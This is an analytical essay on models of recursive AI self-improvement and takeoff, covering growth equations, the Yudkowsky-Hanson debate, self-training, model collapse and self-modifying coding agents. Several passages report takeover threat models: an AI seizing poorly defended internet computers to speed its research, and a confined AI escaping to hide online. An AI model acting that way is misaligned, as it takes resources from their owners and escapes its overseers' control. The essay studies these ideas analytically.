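Here $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is its productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and $\beta$ is positive and allows for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed, the exponent on $A$ is $1-\beta$, which is below 1, so growth fades. If AIs do the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the AIs' efficiency doubles the number that can run at once. Labour then grows in proportion to $A$, and the total exponent becomes $1-\beta+\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the exponent rises from 0.6 to 1.2.

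In this model, the efficiency gains can come from better data, a better architecture or a better optimiser. The outcome depends only on how large the gains are and how hard the next ones are to find.

#### Growth spurts

A total that is above 1 today may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that can speed up one of two necessary computations but not the other. If the two use equal amounts of compute, doubling the efficiency of one makes the whole 1.33 times as efficient, and making it infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. The loop accelerates for a while, then stalls until the AI can also improve the second computation. The loop can also stall when a component is close to its limit. For example, low-level chip code that runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency can only double in efficiency.

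Shortages of human judgement, data or chips for experiments can weaken a link in the same way. Additional feedback paths can strengthen the overall loop. A company whose AI earns more money can buy more chips and data, which improve the AI further, so a loop that fades on fixed hardware might not fade in a growing business. By the authors' own rough estimate, the loop on fixed hardware isn't yet self-sustaining, because better AI boosts research by about 9% and the model requires 15%.

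### The length of a round

Differential equations treat improvement as continuous, but most AI development comes in steps, and a new model can't help build its successor until it has been trained enough to be useful. Ord calls the length of each cycle the "generation time" and shows that it makes singular growth much harder to achieve.

Under the growth law with $k = 2$, $c = 1$ and a starting ability of 1, ability becomes infinite at $t = 1$ if improvement is continuous. If the system instead improves in rounds that each take one unit of time, and adds $A^2$ to its ability in every round, its ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Ability grows very fast but is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each added a finite amount. A fixed generation time therefore rules out singular growth, however large the gain from each round is.

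To get singular growth in steps, a system has to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite period. Write $T_n$ for the length of the $n$-th round and $\Delta A_n$ for the ability gained in it. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular exactly when

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The generation times must have a finite sum and the gains must have no ceiling. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. A ceiling on the gains would limit the system even after infinitely many rounds.

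The length of each round can reverse the ranking in the first table. If the fourth system, whose gains keep rising, needs a year for every round, its growth isn't singular. If the second system, with gains of only 10%/*n*, takes a year for the first round, six months for the next, then three months, and so on, it completes infinitely many rounds within two years and becomes infinitely able. But its twenty-sixth round would have to last less than a second, which shows how unrealistic the first condition is. Rounds lasting 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on shrink too slowly to have this effect, because their total length has no limit.

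The theorem doesn't refer to any particular part of an AI. If a system rewrote its optimiser in every round but each round needed a three-month training run, its growth would not be singular. A new optimiser or chip could help to meet the first condition by shortening training, as could anything else that shortened the round.

Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum. By his estimates, replacing the machines that print the finest chip patterns takes decades, improving the main phase of a model's training takes months, and redesigning a scaffold takes seconds. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

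If rounds of improvement can't get shorter than some minimum, the pace of growth depends on that minimum. A system that gains 10% per round grows by 10% a year if rounds take a year, about threefold if they take a month, and about 142-fold if they take a week. Growth is exponential in all three cases. Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might therefore have several phases. Growth starts at the pace human researchers set, and its rate climbs as AI takes over the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and later it levels off as ability approaches some limit.

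### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law equation, any growth faster than exponential is singular, because every $k$ above 1 leads to infinity by a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of that equation. Suppose that $dA/dt = f(A)$, where $f$ can be any positive function. Climbing a small distance $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, so the total time needed to go from $A_0$ to infinity is

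$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. For $f(A) = A \log A$ the integral is infinite, so growth is not singular, even though $A \log A$ grows faster than $A$ and the proportional growth rate rises forever. The solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. A system that starts at about 2.7 reaches about 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and over 500 million after three.

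An equation like this could arise if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of others to learn from. Continuous models still have only a thin band between exponential and singular growth, and a slight change in how hard ideas are to find could push a system out of it. In models with rounds of fixed length, the band includes every case in which the gain grows more than proportionally with ability. The fourth system in the first table, with its gains of 10%, 20% and 30%, also grows faster than exponentially without being singular. Rising growth rates therefore don't prove that a process is heading for a singularity, and in some cases whether the rate rises depends on how one measures ability.

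### "Flatline, or FOOM"

On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky published a blog post about recursive self-improvement. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process that is good at developing other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" when turned on itself, and that progress at anything like a human pace is very unlikely. "FOOM" is forum slang for an extremely fast takeoff.

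Yudkowsky noted that evolution had produced better brains at a steady or rising rate, though the evolutionary process itself did not improve as brains did. Human brains, which had hardly changed since, had then produced technology at a roughly exponential rate. He saw no reason to expect either pattern if the products began to improve the process that made them. He argued that such a process would either stop or explode unless its returns diminished in exactly the right way, and he counted self-compiling compilers and EURISKO among the cases that stop.

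In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished a lasting feedback loop from a one-time boost. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond gets an extra $500 a year, and that amount doesn't grow. But if someone holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the investment grows by 4% a year and the gains compound. To tell the two apart, he proposed adding extra output from outside and seeing whether the rate of progress rises. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would barely speed up chip development, because computers were not the bottleneck. One commenter disagreed, because engineers have to simulate new chips before making them.

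He then imagined that the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed. If chip speed grows exponentially with the time that researchers have spent thinking, and faster chips make them think faster, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^{y}, \qquad y = -\ln(C - t)$$

where $y$ is the thinking time the researchers have experienced, $t$ is calendar time and $C$ is a date fixed by the starting conditions. At that date $y$ becomes infinite. Yudkowsky stressed that this was an illustration and not a forecast. Bottlenecks survive in the model too. If chip progress would have stalled for ten years in our world, the simulated engineers also experience a ten-year stall, though at 64 times human speed it lasts only about eight weeks of calendar time.

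In the comments, Yudkowsky said that the recursive version of a process would be slower than the original if returns were sublinear, meaning that doubling the input less than doubles the output. But his own rule can give the opposite result. It turns progress that grows as $\sqrt{t}$ into $dy/dt = \sqrt{y}$, which grows as $t^2/4$. This soon overtakes the original and keeps growing, though it doesn't explode.

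The economist Robin Hanson replied that a loop in which each factor encourages the next doesn't have to accelerate, and that Yudkowsky's model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. The elasticity condition supports his first point, since every link in a loop can be positive while the loop's total elasticity is less than 1.

Another critic said the claim was convincing only if no part of the process had negative feedback, meaning an effect that slows the system more as it grows. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns. He suggested that bureaucracy holds back human economies in this way, but thought an AI wouldn't suffer from it. Another commenter pointed to hard limits, such as the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages without error. Yudkowsky accepted that limits exist, but said they make little difference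 if they are far above the human level.

The logistic equation supports him on that point. If the ceiling $K$ is a million times the starting ability, the system grows almost exponentially until it is thousands of times more able than at the start. Such negative feedback prevents a takeoff only if it sets in early.

But negative feedback can also keep growth steadily exponential, within the narrow range between fading and accelerating that Yudkowsky thought a process would almost certainly miss. In the power-law equation, growth is exponential only if $k$ is exactly 1; otherwise the growth rate rises or falls. A minimum generation time removes the need for this precision. A system can accelerate at first as its rounds get shorter, then grow exponentially once they can't get any shorter, provided that each round still adds about the same percentage.

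The claim also conflates the shape of the curve, which depends on $k$, with its pace, which depends on $c$ and the length of the rounds. As one reader of Yudkowsky's posts pointed out, an exponential can have any growth rate, and the equation has no threshold separating fast growth from slow. A process with $k = 0.9$ fades by the economists' definition, yet in the second table it starts at 10% growth a year and multiplies ability a thousandfold in under a century. A system that gained 10% from each three-month training run would improve by about 46% a year for as long as those gains continued.

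## The argument that bounded changes cannot produce an explosion

The commenter who denied that Claude is a seed AI gave one reason and two examples. Written out in full, with the stronger conclusion that a seed AI must change its optimiser or its chips, the argument is:

1. A seed AI must be able to carry itself through takeoff.
2. A kind of change whose total gain has a ceiling cannot carry a system through takeoff, however often the system repeats it.
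3. Gradient updates, including those from training on its own outputs, have such a ceiling.
4. Rewriting the optimiser and designing better accelerators have no such ceiling.
5. Therefore a seed AI must be able to rewrite its optimiser or design better accelerators.

### What follows from the premises

Part of this argument is valid. If a seed AI has to get through takeoff, and repeated gradient updates can't get it there, it must be able to make some other kind of change. The commenter claimed about this much.

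The conclusion does not follow from the four premises. Even if new optimisers and chips have no ceiling, other kinds of change may have none either. An AI might design a new architecture, write better training data or build harder tests, and none of the premises implies that these have a ceiling. The argument needs an unstated premise that every other kind of change has a ceiling, and that every combination of them does too.

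With that premise added, the argument no longer needs premise 4. If only new optimisers or chips can take a system through takeoff, a seed AI needs one of them, whether or not the gains from them have a ceiling. Premise 4 matters only for showing that a seed AI is possible, and it is too weak to show that, because a loop with no ceiling can still take millions of years to produce large gains.

It's also unclear what counts as one kind of change. "Gradient updates" suggests a single training run with a fixed loss and fixed examples, whereas "rewriting the optimiser" covers every possible update rule. But a single new update rule may also give a one-off gain, just as a single training run does. If we let the optimiser change repeatedly, we should also let training repeat with new data and tasks. We would then need experiments on self-training, optimisers and chips to find out whether the ceilings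 still differ.

### Why repeating one change can run out

The best support for premise 2 is that repetition under fixed conditions often converges. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives a simple model of this when setting out the case that self-improvement will fizzle. An AI invests some amount of work in improving itself and gets back only the logarithm of that amount. It adds the return to its original work and tries again. If it starts with 100 units and the logarithm is natural, the return is 4.605 in the first round, 4.650 in the second and 4.651 in the third, and hardly changes after that.

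However, the result depends on whether the gains accumulate. In this model, every round starts from the same 100 units plus the latest return. If the AI instead keeps every return and adds the next one to it, its total goes from 100 to 104.6, 109.3 and 113.9, reaches about 680 after 100 rounds, and grows without limit. The returns are logarithmic in both cases. A compiler that compiles itself behaves like the first case, which converges, because each pass starts again from the same source code.

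Even when a kind of change converges, premise 2 holds only if the ceiling is too low for takeoff. The premise also doesn't cover a system that combines that change with others, as a real AI project would.

### One bounded change after another

In a sense, every improvement is a one-time gain. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but that's no reason to expect invention to stop at any particular point.

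Suppose each new idea doubles a system's ability and then yields no further gain. After ten ideas the system is 1,024 times as able, and after twenty about a million times. If it finds one idea a year, growth is exponential. If the first idea takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the tenth arrives after 1,023 years and growth is linear. In both cases ability can grow without limit, even though the gain from each idea is limited. This requires a continuing supply of new ideas, and the rate of growth depends on how hard they are to find.

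Robin Hanson thinks that most growth works roughly this way. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet these tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that good tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as big ideas, and that the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. He didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea.

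Hanson said much the same about cities and minds. A city works well mostly because people have got many details right, and he expected minds to improve gradually too, because their parts depend on one another in ways nobody understands well enough to redesign them all at once. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that the world economy grows fairly steadily, doubling about every fifteen years, because a typical innovation is tiny compared with the whole economy.

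If Hanson is right, premise 2 is a poor guide to growth, because an economy can keep doubling through changes that each run out quickly. But he did not conclude that AI would take off suddenly. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubted, in which a small team finds one big innovation in AI architecture and its system rapidly improves. Hanson also thought that loops of tools improving tools usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed world growth rates.

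Some of Hanson's forecasts have aged badly. He expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes. The case for many small innovations doesn't depend on uploads, however. The same essay describes the researcher Paul Christiano as the new leading defender of gradual takeoff, after he revisited some of Hanson's arguments in a 2018 post.

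### A bounded change that tips a loop

A bounded change can also alter how another process behaves. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Its behaviour depended on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While $k$ was below 1, the neutron level rose and then levelled off each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod further out. Pulling the rod out another twelve inches raised $k$ to 1.0006, and the level then doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

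Pulling out a rod is a bounded change because the rod can move only so far. But a small movement was enough to turn a process that levelled off into one that kept growing. Strengthening a single link had a similar effect in the earlier example with elasticities.

Yudkowsky used the reactor as an illustration and warned against treating it as evidence about intelligence. He still thought something similar could happen to an AI that got more of the same hardware. The extra hardware could increase the gain from every improvement to the AI's algorithms, and so turn a fading loop of self-improvement into a growing one. He saw almost no way to estimate how likely this was.

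### Multiplying bounded gains

Changes that all have ceilings can go a long way without any recursion if their gains multiply. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, list about thirty levels at which an AI could improve, ranging from faster processors and better training data to new subprograms and a rewritten core. They assume that returns at each level diminish so sharply that it can only double the AI's power. If the gains multiply, the total is

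$$2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

so a system that started at the human level would be worth about a billion people.

Four of their levels concern hardware, and one is rewriting the AI's core, which could include its optimiser. Leaving out all five still gives a factor of $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. If the assumptions hold, an AI could take off without changing its optimiser or hardware, and without any of its gains helping to produce the next.

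The result depends heavily on the assumed gain per level, though. A gain of 50% at each of the thirty levels multiplies to about 190,000, and a gain of 10% to only about 17. Turchin and Denkenberger also offer separate guesses for the various levels, which multiply to about $10^{33}$, but they say this isn't a meaningful prediction.

The gains may not multiply either. Suppose an AI's work consists of thirty equal parts, done one after another, and each improvement doubles the speed of a different part. After all thirty improvements, the whole job runs twice as fast, whereas thirty doublings that multiplied would make it about a billion times as fast. Gains multiply when each one improves the whole job, as when a program needs half as many steps and the chip performs each step in half the time.

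Turchin and Denkenberger support their assumption with computer chess. A chess program has to examine about three times as many positions to look one move deeper, so adding computing power has diminishing returns. However, in the data they cite, the effects of adding processor cores and of making the processors faster multiplied when researchers combined them. This evidence covers only one pair of levels, both of them hardware. Thirty levels form 435 pairs, and in many of these the two levels could interfere with each other.

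Small gains can also take a lot of testing to confirm. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, confirming that a new version of a chess program is 1% better takes more than 10,000 games against the old version, or about a day on a home computer. The number of games grows with the inverse square of the gain, so confirming a 0.1% improvement would take about a million games, or more than three months. An AI that relied on a long series of small improvements would need either a great deal of testing or a faster way to judge them.

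Even if all the gains multiply, a fixed list of thirty bounded factors has a bounded product. To improve without limit, an AI would need to keep finding new levels at which to make gains.

### Human civilisation

Human history is the hardest case for premise 2. Yudkowsky himself treated human brains as roughly constant over the past ten thousand years, yet knowledge and output have grown enormously in that time. His claim is compatible with learning, which changes the brain's connections but not the rules by which it learns, much as training changes a model's weights but not the optimiser.

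A participant in the discussion about Claude argued the other way, using people as an example. The participant wrote that we can learn to correct our mistakes, but we improve the contents of our brains and not the brains themselves, so our lifespans, our learning speed and the tools our brains give us all limit our progress. These limits are serious for one person, but people get around much of the problem by teaching one another and writing things down, so a new generation can start from what the last one knew.

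Growth accelerated under these conditions. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that growth rates rose substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the size of the population. Human brains did change over that time, but they had reached roughly their present form before farming and industry began.

#### Yudkowsky's reading

Yudkowsky compared the brain to a protected part of a program that runs in the background while everything it works on changes. Discoveries lead to more discoveries, so progress can speed up, but the brain making them doesn't improve much. He expected progress to follow a completely different curve for an AI able to rewrite the equivalent of its brain. If people instead got a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe the economy would double every seven years or so.

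His reading doesn't support premise 2, because he accepts that growth can continue and even accelerate while the brain's learning rules stay fixed. He claims only that such growth is slow compared with what an AI could achieve by rewriting itself.

#### Hanson's reply

Hanson understood Yudkowsky to claim that deeper changes produce larger jumps in growth, and checked this against history. He estimated that the transitions to humans, to farming and to industry changed growth rates by similar amounts, although only the first involved a new kind of brain.

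He did not think that writing and scientific thinking could explain the rise of farming and industry. Few people could write when farming began, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He thought it more plausible that farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. He also argued that the ability to rewrite itself would not give an AI the wisdom to do so usefully. EURISKO is consistent with this, since it could edit its own rules and still ran out of improvements.

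Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought of farming as a major innovation. But he noted that farming supported many more people, who could all think, so an ordinary discovery may have strengthened the process that produced discoveries.

This concession matters more for the argument about seed AIs than the dispute over growth rates does. Farming helped to produce the next round of improvements without changing the brain's design or its learning rules. The three transitions are a small sample with disputed causes, and none involved a mind redesigning how it learns. They are good evidence that growth doesn't require such a redesign, but we can infer little from them about how much faster growth would be with one.

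#### How far the comparison goes

The number of people grew more than a thousandfold, from a few million before farming to about eight billion, while the design of their brains stayed the same. This growth probably mattered a great deal, since progress in Jones's growth model fades when the number of researchers is fixed. An AI can similarly increase its population by running more copies of itself, without a new chip design or a new optimiser.

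A defender of premise 2 could say that language and writing gave people a huge one-time advantage, and that AIs trained on human text already have it. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that going from no ability to accumulate knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. But he doubts that people are anywhere near the limit of this ability, since we can't copy a skill from one brain to another, and AIs could.

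Another defence is to count writing and science as changes to humanity's optimiser. That is reasonable only if "optimiser" has a wide sense, and in that sense an AI could also change its optimiser while keeping Adam and its present chips, for instance by inventing a better way to choose experiments.

### Large gains that eventually stop

Premise 1, that a seed AI must carry itself through takeoff, could mislead even though it sounds like a matter of definition. "Carry itself" might rule out more outside help than it should, and "takeoff" might suggest growth without end.

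An AI might take off by using its earnings to pay for better accelerators designed by human engineers. If it still counts as a seed AI, the conclusion that a seed AI must be able to design chips or rewrite its optimiser is too strong. If not, the argument leaves out a route to takeoff.

Takeoff also requires only a finite gain in ability, so one kind of bounded change could produce all of it if the limit is high enough. A much lower limit may be enough to take a system past human level. Suppose a kind of change can multiply ability by at most five. A system that starts at a tenth of human ability can reach only half of human ability, while one that starts at half can reach two and a half times human ability. Since human researchers keep raising the starting point, the same bounded change could be harmless in one model and dangerous in a later one.

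In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described a one-time gain of this sort. An AI running on a thousand processors calculates that its planned improvements will take another fifty years, so it takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. If this gave it a thousand times as much computing power, and its research sped up in proportion, the fifty years would shrink to about 18 days. The AI would have done this without redesigning a chip, but it couldn't keep doing it, because the supply of such computers is finite. Yudkowsky cautioned that extra hardware does little for a poor algorithm. A full thousandfold speed-up is also optimistic, because some of the research would have to happen one step after another.

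Turchin and Denkenberger consider an AI that its developers have confined to a computer, where it can't get better hardware and may not be able to edit its code. They guess that learning and better rules for thinking could still make it 10 to 1,000 times as intelligent. They think this would probably be enough for it to escape and hide on the internet, but not to build advanced nanotechnology. They also think an AI that is unusually good at something like programming could become dangerous before its general intelligence reaches human level. These are guesses, but they illustrate why a limit on self-improvement is not very reassuring unless it is below the level at which people lose control.

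## Self-improvement that leaves the optimiser and the chips alone

The argument that a seed AI must change its optimiser or chips to take off depends on there being a limit to how far gradient updates can improve a model, even when the model produces its own training data. Some experiments support such a limit, but in others a fixed learning rule took a system from random behaviour to far above human level. Much of the difference comes from how the system distinguishes better outputs from worse ones.

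### How a model trains on its own outputs

Most methods repeat four steps. A model generates several answers to each problem, and an evaluator scores them. A program keeps only the answers with good scores. Gradient updates then make the model more likely to give answers like these, and the updated model starts the next round. In STaR, an early method that *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* treats as the ancestor of many others, the model writes out its reasoning and trains only on reasoning that led to a correct answer.

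The scores make this more than repetition. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem 1% of the time. In 100 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and training on the successes raises the rate. If it never succeeds, the program has nothing to keep, so the model learns nothing about that problem.

The evaluator can limit how much a model improves. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but convincing, and 70% are obviously wrong. The evaluator accepts everything in the first two groups, and training makes the model reproduce the mix of accepted answers. After one round, two thirds of its answers are correct and one third are convincing mistakes, and further rounds change nothing. If the evaluator instead accepts all the convincing mistakes but only 90% of the correct answers, accuracy rises to 64% in the first round, then declines, falling below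 half by the seventh. The survey cites work on learned reward models in which true quality likewise rose, peaked and then fell as training optimised further for the reward.

The model's size matters too, since a fixed number of weights can store only so much. More training may not help with some skills. The survey mentions a class of procedures that models can carry out step by step but can't absorb by training on worked examples.

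A fixed set of problems also runs out. The model can write new ones, but the survey reports that models rewarded for writing problems tend to settle on the narrow range of problems that earns the reward.

Finally, a model can lose the variety of approaches that the method depends on. Training on one successful approach makes it try others less often, including ones it may need for harder problems. Training can also break down when the evaluator is reliable. In one set of coding experiments that the survey describes, the first-attempt success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, although the reward came from a genuine check of the code. Two standard ways of keeping a model close to its earlier version did not prevent this.

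None of these ceilings is specific to the optimiser or the chips. A better evaluator, a larger model, new problems or deliberately preserving variety can each raise one of them.

### From random play to superhuman Go

The clearest case of large improvement under a fixed learning rule is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. It started with random weights and had no human games to learn from.

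Its neural network took in a board position and produced a probability for each move and a forecast of who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search through about 1,600 possible continuations. The search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. When the game ended, gradient updates moved the network's guesses towards the moves that the search had preferred and its forecast towards the actual result. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss for one position was

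$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is the result of the game (1 or −1), $v$ is the network's forecast, $\pi_a$ is how strongly the search favoured move $a$, and $p_a$ is the probability that the network gave it. The updated network then guided better searches, and these supplied better targets for the next updates. After three days of this, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by 100 games to 0.

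Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that the learning algorithms in this line of work remained fixed and human-designed. AlphaGo Zero's chips also stayed the same during its run. Its training was still recursive within Go, because the weights helped produce the data that improved them. If the premise means that gradient updates can't take a system from far below human ability to far above it, AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample, at least for a single skill.

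AlphaGo Zero had unusual advantages. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program never learned from a wrong result that looked right. It played against itself, so its opponent got stronger as it improved. A computer can also play millions of games quickly. AlphaGo Zero's skill did have a ceiling, because nothing beats perfect play, but that ceiling was far above the best humans. Skill at Go does not help with designing learning programs, so the self-improvement could not extend beyond the game.

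### Language models that grade themselves or set their own problems

Language models often work in areas where nothing judges an answer the way the rules of Go decide a game. One response is self-rewarding training, in which the same model writes answers and grades them, and its gradient updates can improve both skills. The survey calls this the first widely noted case of a genuinely recursive training loop. Unlike a fixed evaluator, a grader that improves can raise the limit on what the next round of training can achieve.

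However, a model that grades its own answers tends to make the same errors when grading as when writing. The survey cites a study by Tan and colleagues of rewards that depend on the model's own confidence. These rewards were too high for mistakes the model was very sure of, so training reinforced those mistakes.

In an experiment called Mirror Loop, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, on four families of tasks and with their weights unchanged. Without any outside check, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the rounds. A single verification step in the third round was enough to make the answers change more again. The experiment measured how much the answers changed, not how good they were, but the result fits earlier findings that models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes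 make it worse.

Other methods borrow self-play from Go. SPIN trains a model against its own previous version and provably converges on the distribution of the training data, which therefore limits how far the model can improve. Absolute Zero and R-Zero use no human-written problems. In R-Zero, a "Challenger" writes problems at the edge of what a "Solver" can do, and both develop from the same base model. Agent0 does something similar with tasks that require tools.

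A model can set itself problems that it can't yet solve, because many problems are easier to create or check than to solve. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant and then set the problem of factoring the result, which is much harder. It already has the answer, so it can mark any attempt.

According to the survey, this kind of self-play works remarkably well where a program can check the results. According to a study it cites, self-play normally collapses unless the developers control which problems enter the training set and what ties the reward to reality.

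The survey ranks evaluators from formal proof checkers, through tests that run code, to learned judges and finally a model's confidence in itself. The same pattern appears throughout the survey, with the largest demonstrated gains near the top of this ranking and the smallest near the bottom. The survey describes this pattern as qualitative, not as a measured law, and it may partly reflect the fact that progress is easiest to demonstrate where answers are easiest to check. Even so, it counts against using gradient updates to separate bounded from unbounded self-improvement. All the training methods in the ranking change weights by gradient updates, yet some stall after a few rounds and others keep improving for a long time.

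The survey also summarises a position paper by Tom Schaul, who argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if its feedback is informative and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. Schaul does not list a new optimiser or a new chip as a condition, though either might help the agent reach the limit that these conditions allow more quickly.

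### Model collapse

Training goes worst when a model imitates its own outputs with nothing to separate good ones from bad. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained this way over several generations lose the rare parts of the original data and degenerate, a process called model collapse.

Finite samples are enough to cause it. Suppose a model produces a certain phrase once in every 1,000 outputs, and its successor trains on 1,000 of them. There is a 37% chance that the phrase doesn't appear at all. If the successor reproduces its training sample exactly, the phrase is then gone for good, because no later model will ever see it. Let $D_n$ be the chance that two random outputs differ after $n$ rounds, and let $N$ be the number of outputs in each training sample. On average,

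$$D_n = D_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 1,000 outputs per round, half of the variety disappears after about 693 rounds, compared with about 69 rounds for 100 outputs. Real models generalise from their samples instead of copying them, so they will lose variety at a different rate, but by the same mechanism.

#### Zenil's result

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, turned this into a general argument against a singularity driven by self-training. In the basic model, $P$ is the true distribution of data, $Q_t$ is what the model produces in round $t$, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside. If the next model matches its training data perfectly, then

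$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

so each round multiplies the gap between the model and the truth by $1-\alpha_t$. With a constant outside share above zero, the gap shrinks towards nothing. With no outside signal, this idealised model stays where it is, and a realistic one that trains on finite samples drifts and loses variety.

An early version of the paper claimed that collapse follows whenever the outside share tends to zero. Zenil argued that an increasingly autonomous AI would meet this condition. The current version no longer treats a vanishing share as decisive. It gives more weight to the cumulative effect of outside corrections, the sample size, how much old data the system retains and the form of the update.

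The equation shows why the early claim was too strong. If the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the share tends to zero, but the gap still closes because after $n$ rounds it is $1/(n+1)$ of its starting size. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never shrinks below half its starting size. Both calculations leave out sampling noise, which makes a falling share more dangerous in practice.

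The result depends on other assumptions too. The model must be trained only to match the distribution of its training data, and that data must increasingly come from the model itself, with no independent test of its quality. Zenil counts simulator results, feedback from an environment and answers that pass an external checker as outside signal. The theorem therefore does not cover AlphaGo Zero or self-play with a proof checker, even though the system generates all the data in both cases.

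The early version answered that perfect checkers exist for games and formal mathematics but not for language or the physical world, and that a learned judge would be subject to the same collapse. This is a serious problem for training on essays or long-term plans, but less so for AI research, much of which consists of running experiments. If a model proposes a new mix of training data, the training run shows whether the loss went down, whatever the model predicted. A model that learns from such experiments can be independent of people without being isolated from the world, a distinction Zenil now makes explicitly.

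Zenil also relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a model can't gain information about the outside world just by processing what it already has. Like Mahoney's bound on self-improving programs, the theorem limits information, not ability. The current version of Zenil's paper accepts that more computation can bring out useful structure already present in the data.

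Zenil tested the role of outside checks in a small experiment in which three versions of a system had to infer the hidden program behind a set of observations. All three agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted.

| How the system got new evidence | Accuracy on outside tests | Found the exact program |
|---|---|---|
| From its own predictions | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| From independent checks of random cases | 99.0% | 87.5% |
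| From independent checks of cases it chose | 100% | 100% |

Choosing which cases to check also reduced the average time to find the program from 7.25 rounds to 5.04. This is a toy problem, but it isolates the variable well and illustrates that a system can be entirely self-consistent without learning anything.

Collapse matters to the argument about seed AIs mainly because new optimisers and chips don't prevent it. A model that only imitates itself would do so more efficiently with a better optimiser and more quickly with a faster chip. To avoid collapse, it needs outside signal. The minimum amount is unknown, and the survey lists it among the field's open problems.

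### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Some systems also leave the weights alone and change only the scaffold. This should be an even more limited kind of self-improvement, since the underlying model never learns.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is an early example of a system that improves its own code without changing the optimiser that trains its language model. It starts with a short program, the "improver", that prompts the language model for several better versions of another program and returns the best one. The system then runs the improver on its own code, and scores each new improver by how well it improves programs for a set of test tasks. The results depended on the language model's weights, as later improvers did better than the original with GPT-4 but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

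The Gödel Agent can change more of itself. As *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* explains, it replaces parts of its own program while running and can, in principle, search every possible agent design.

#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help, but it replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and keeps an archive of working versions. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent looks at the records of its failed tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

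The agent could rewrite its tools, prompts and way of working, but not the language model, the tests, or the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. The model was always Claude 3.5 Sonnet during self-modification.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Changes included letting the agent view part of a file at a time, replace a single passage without rewriting the whole file, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Scores fell twice along the line of agents that led to the best one.

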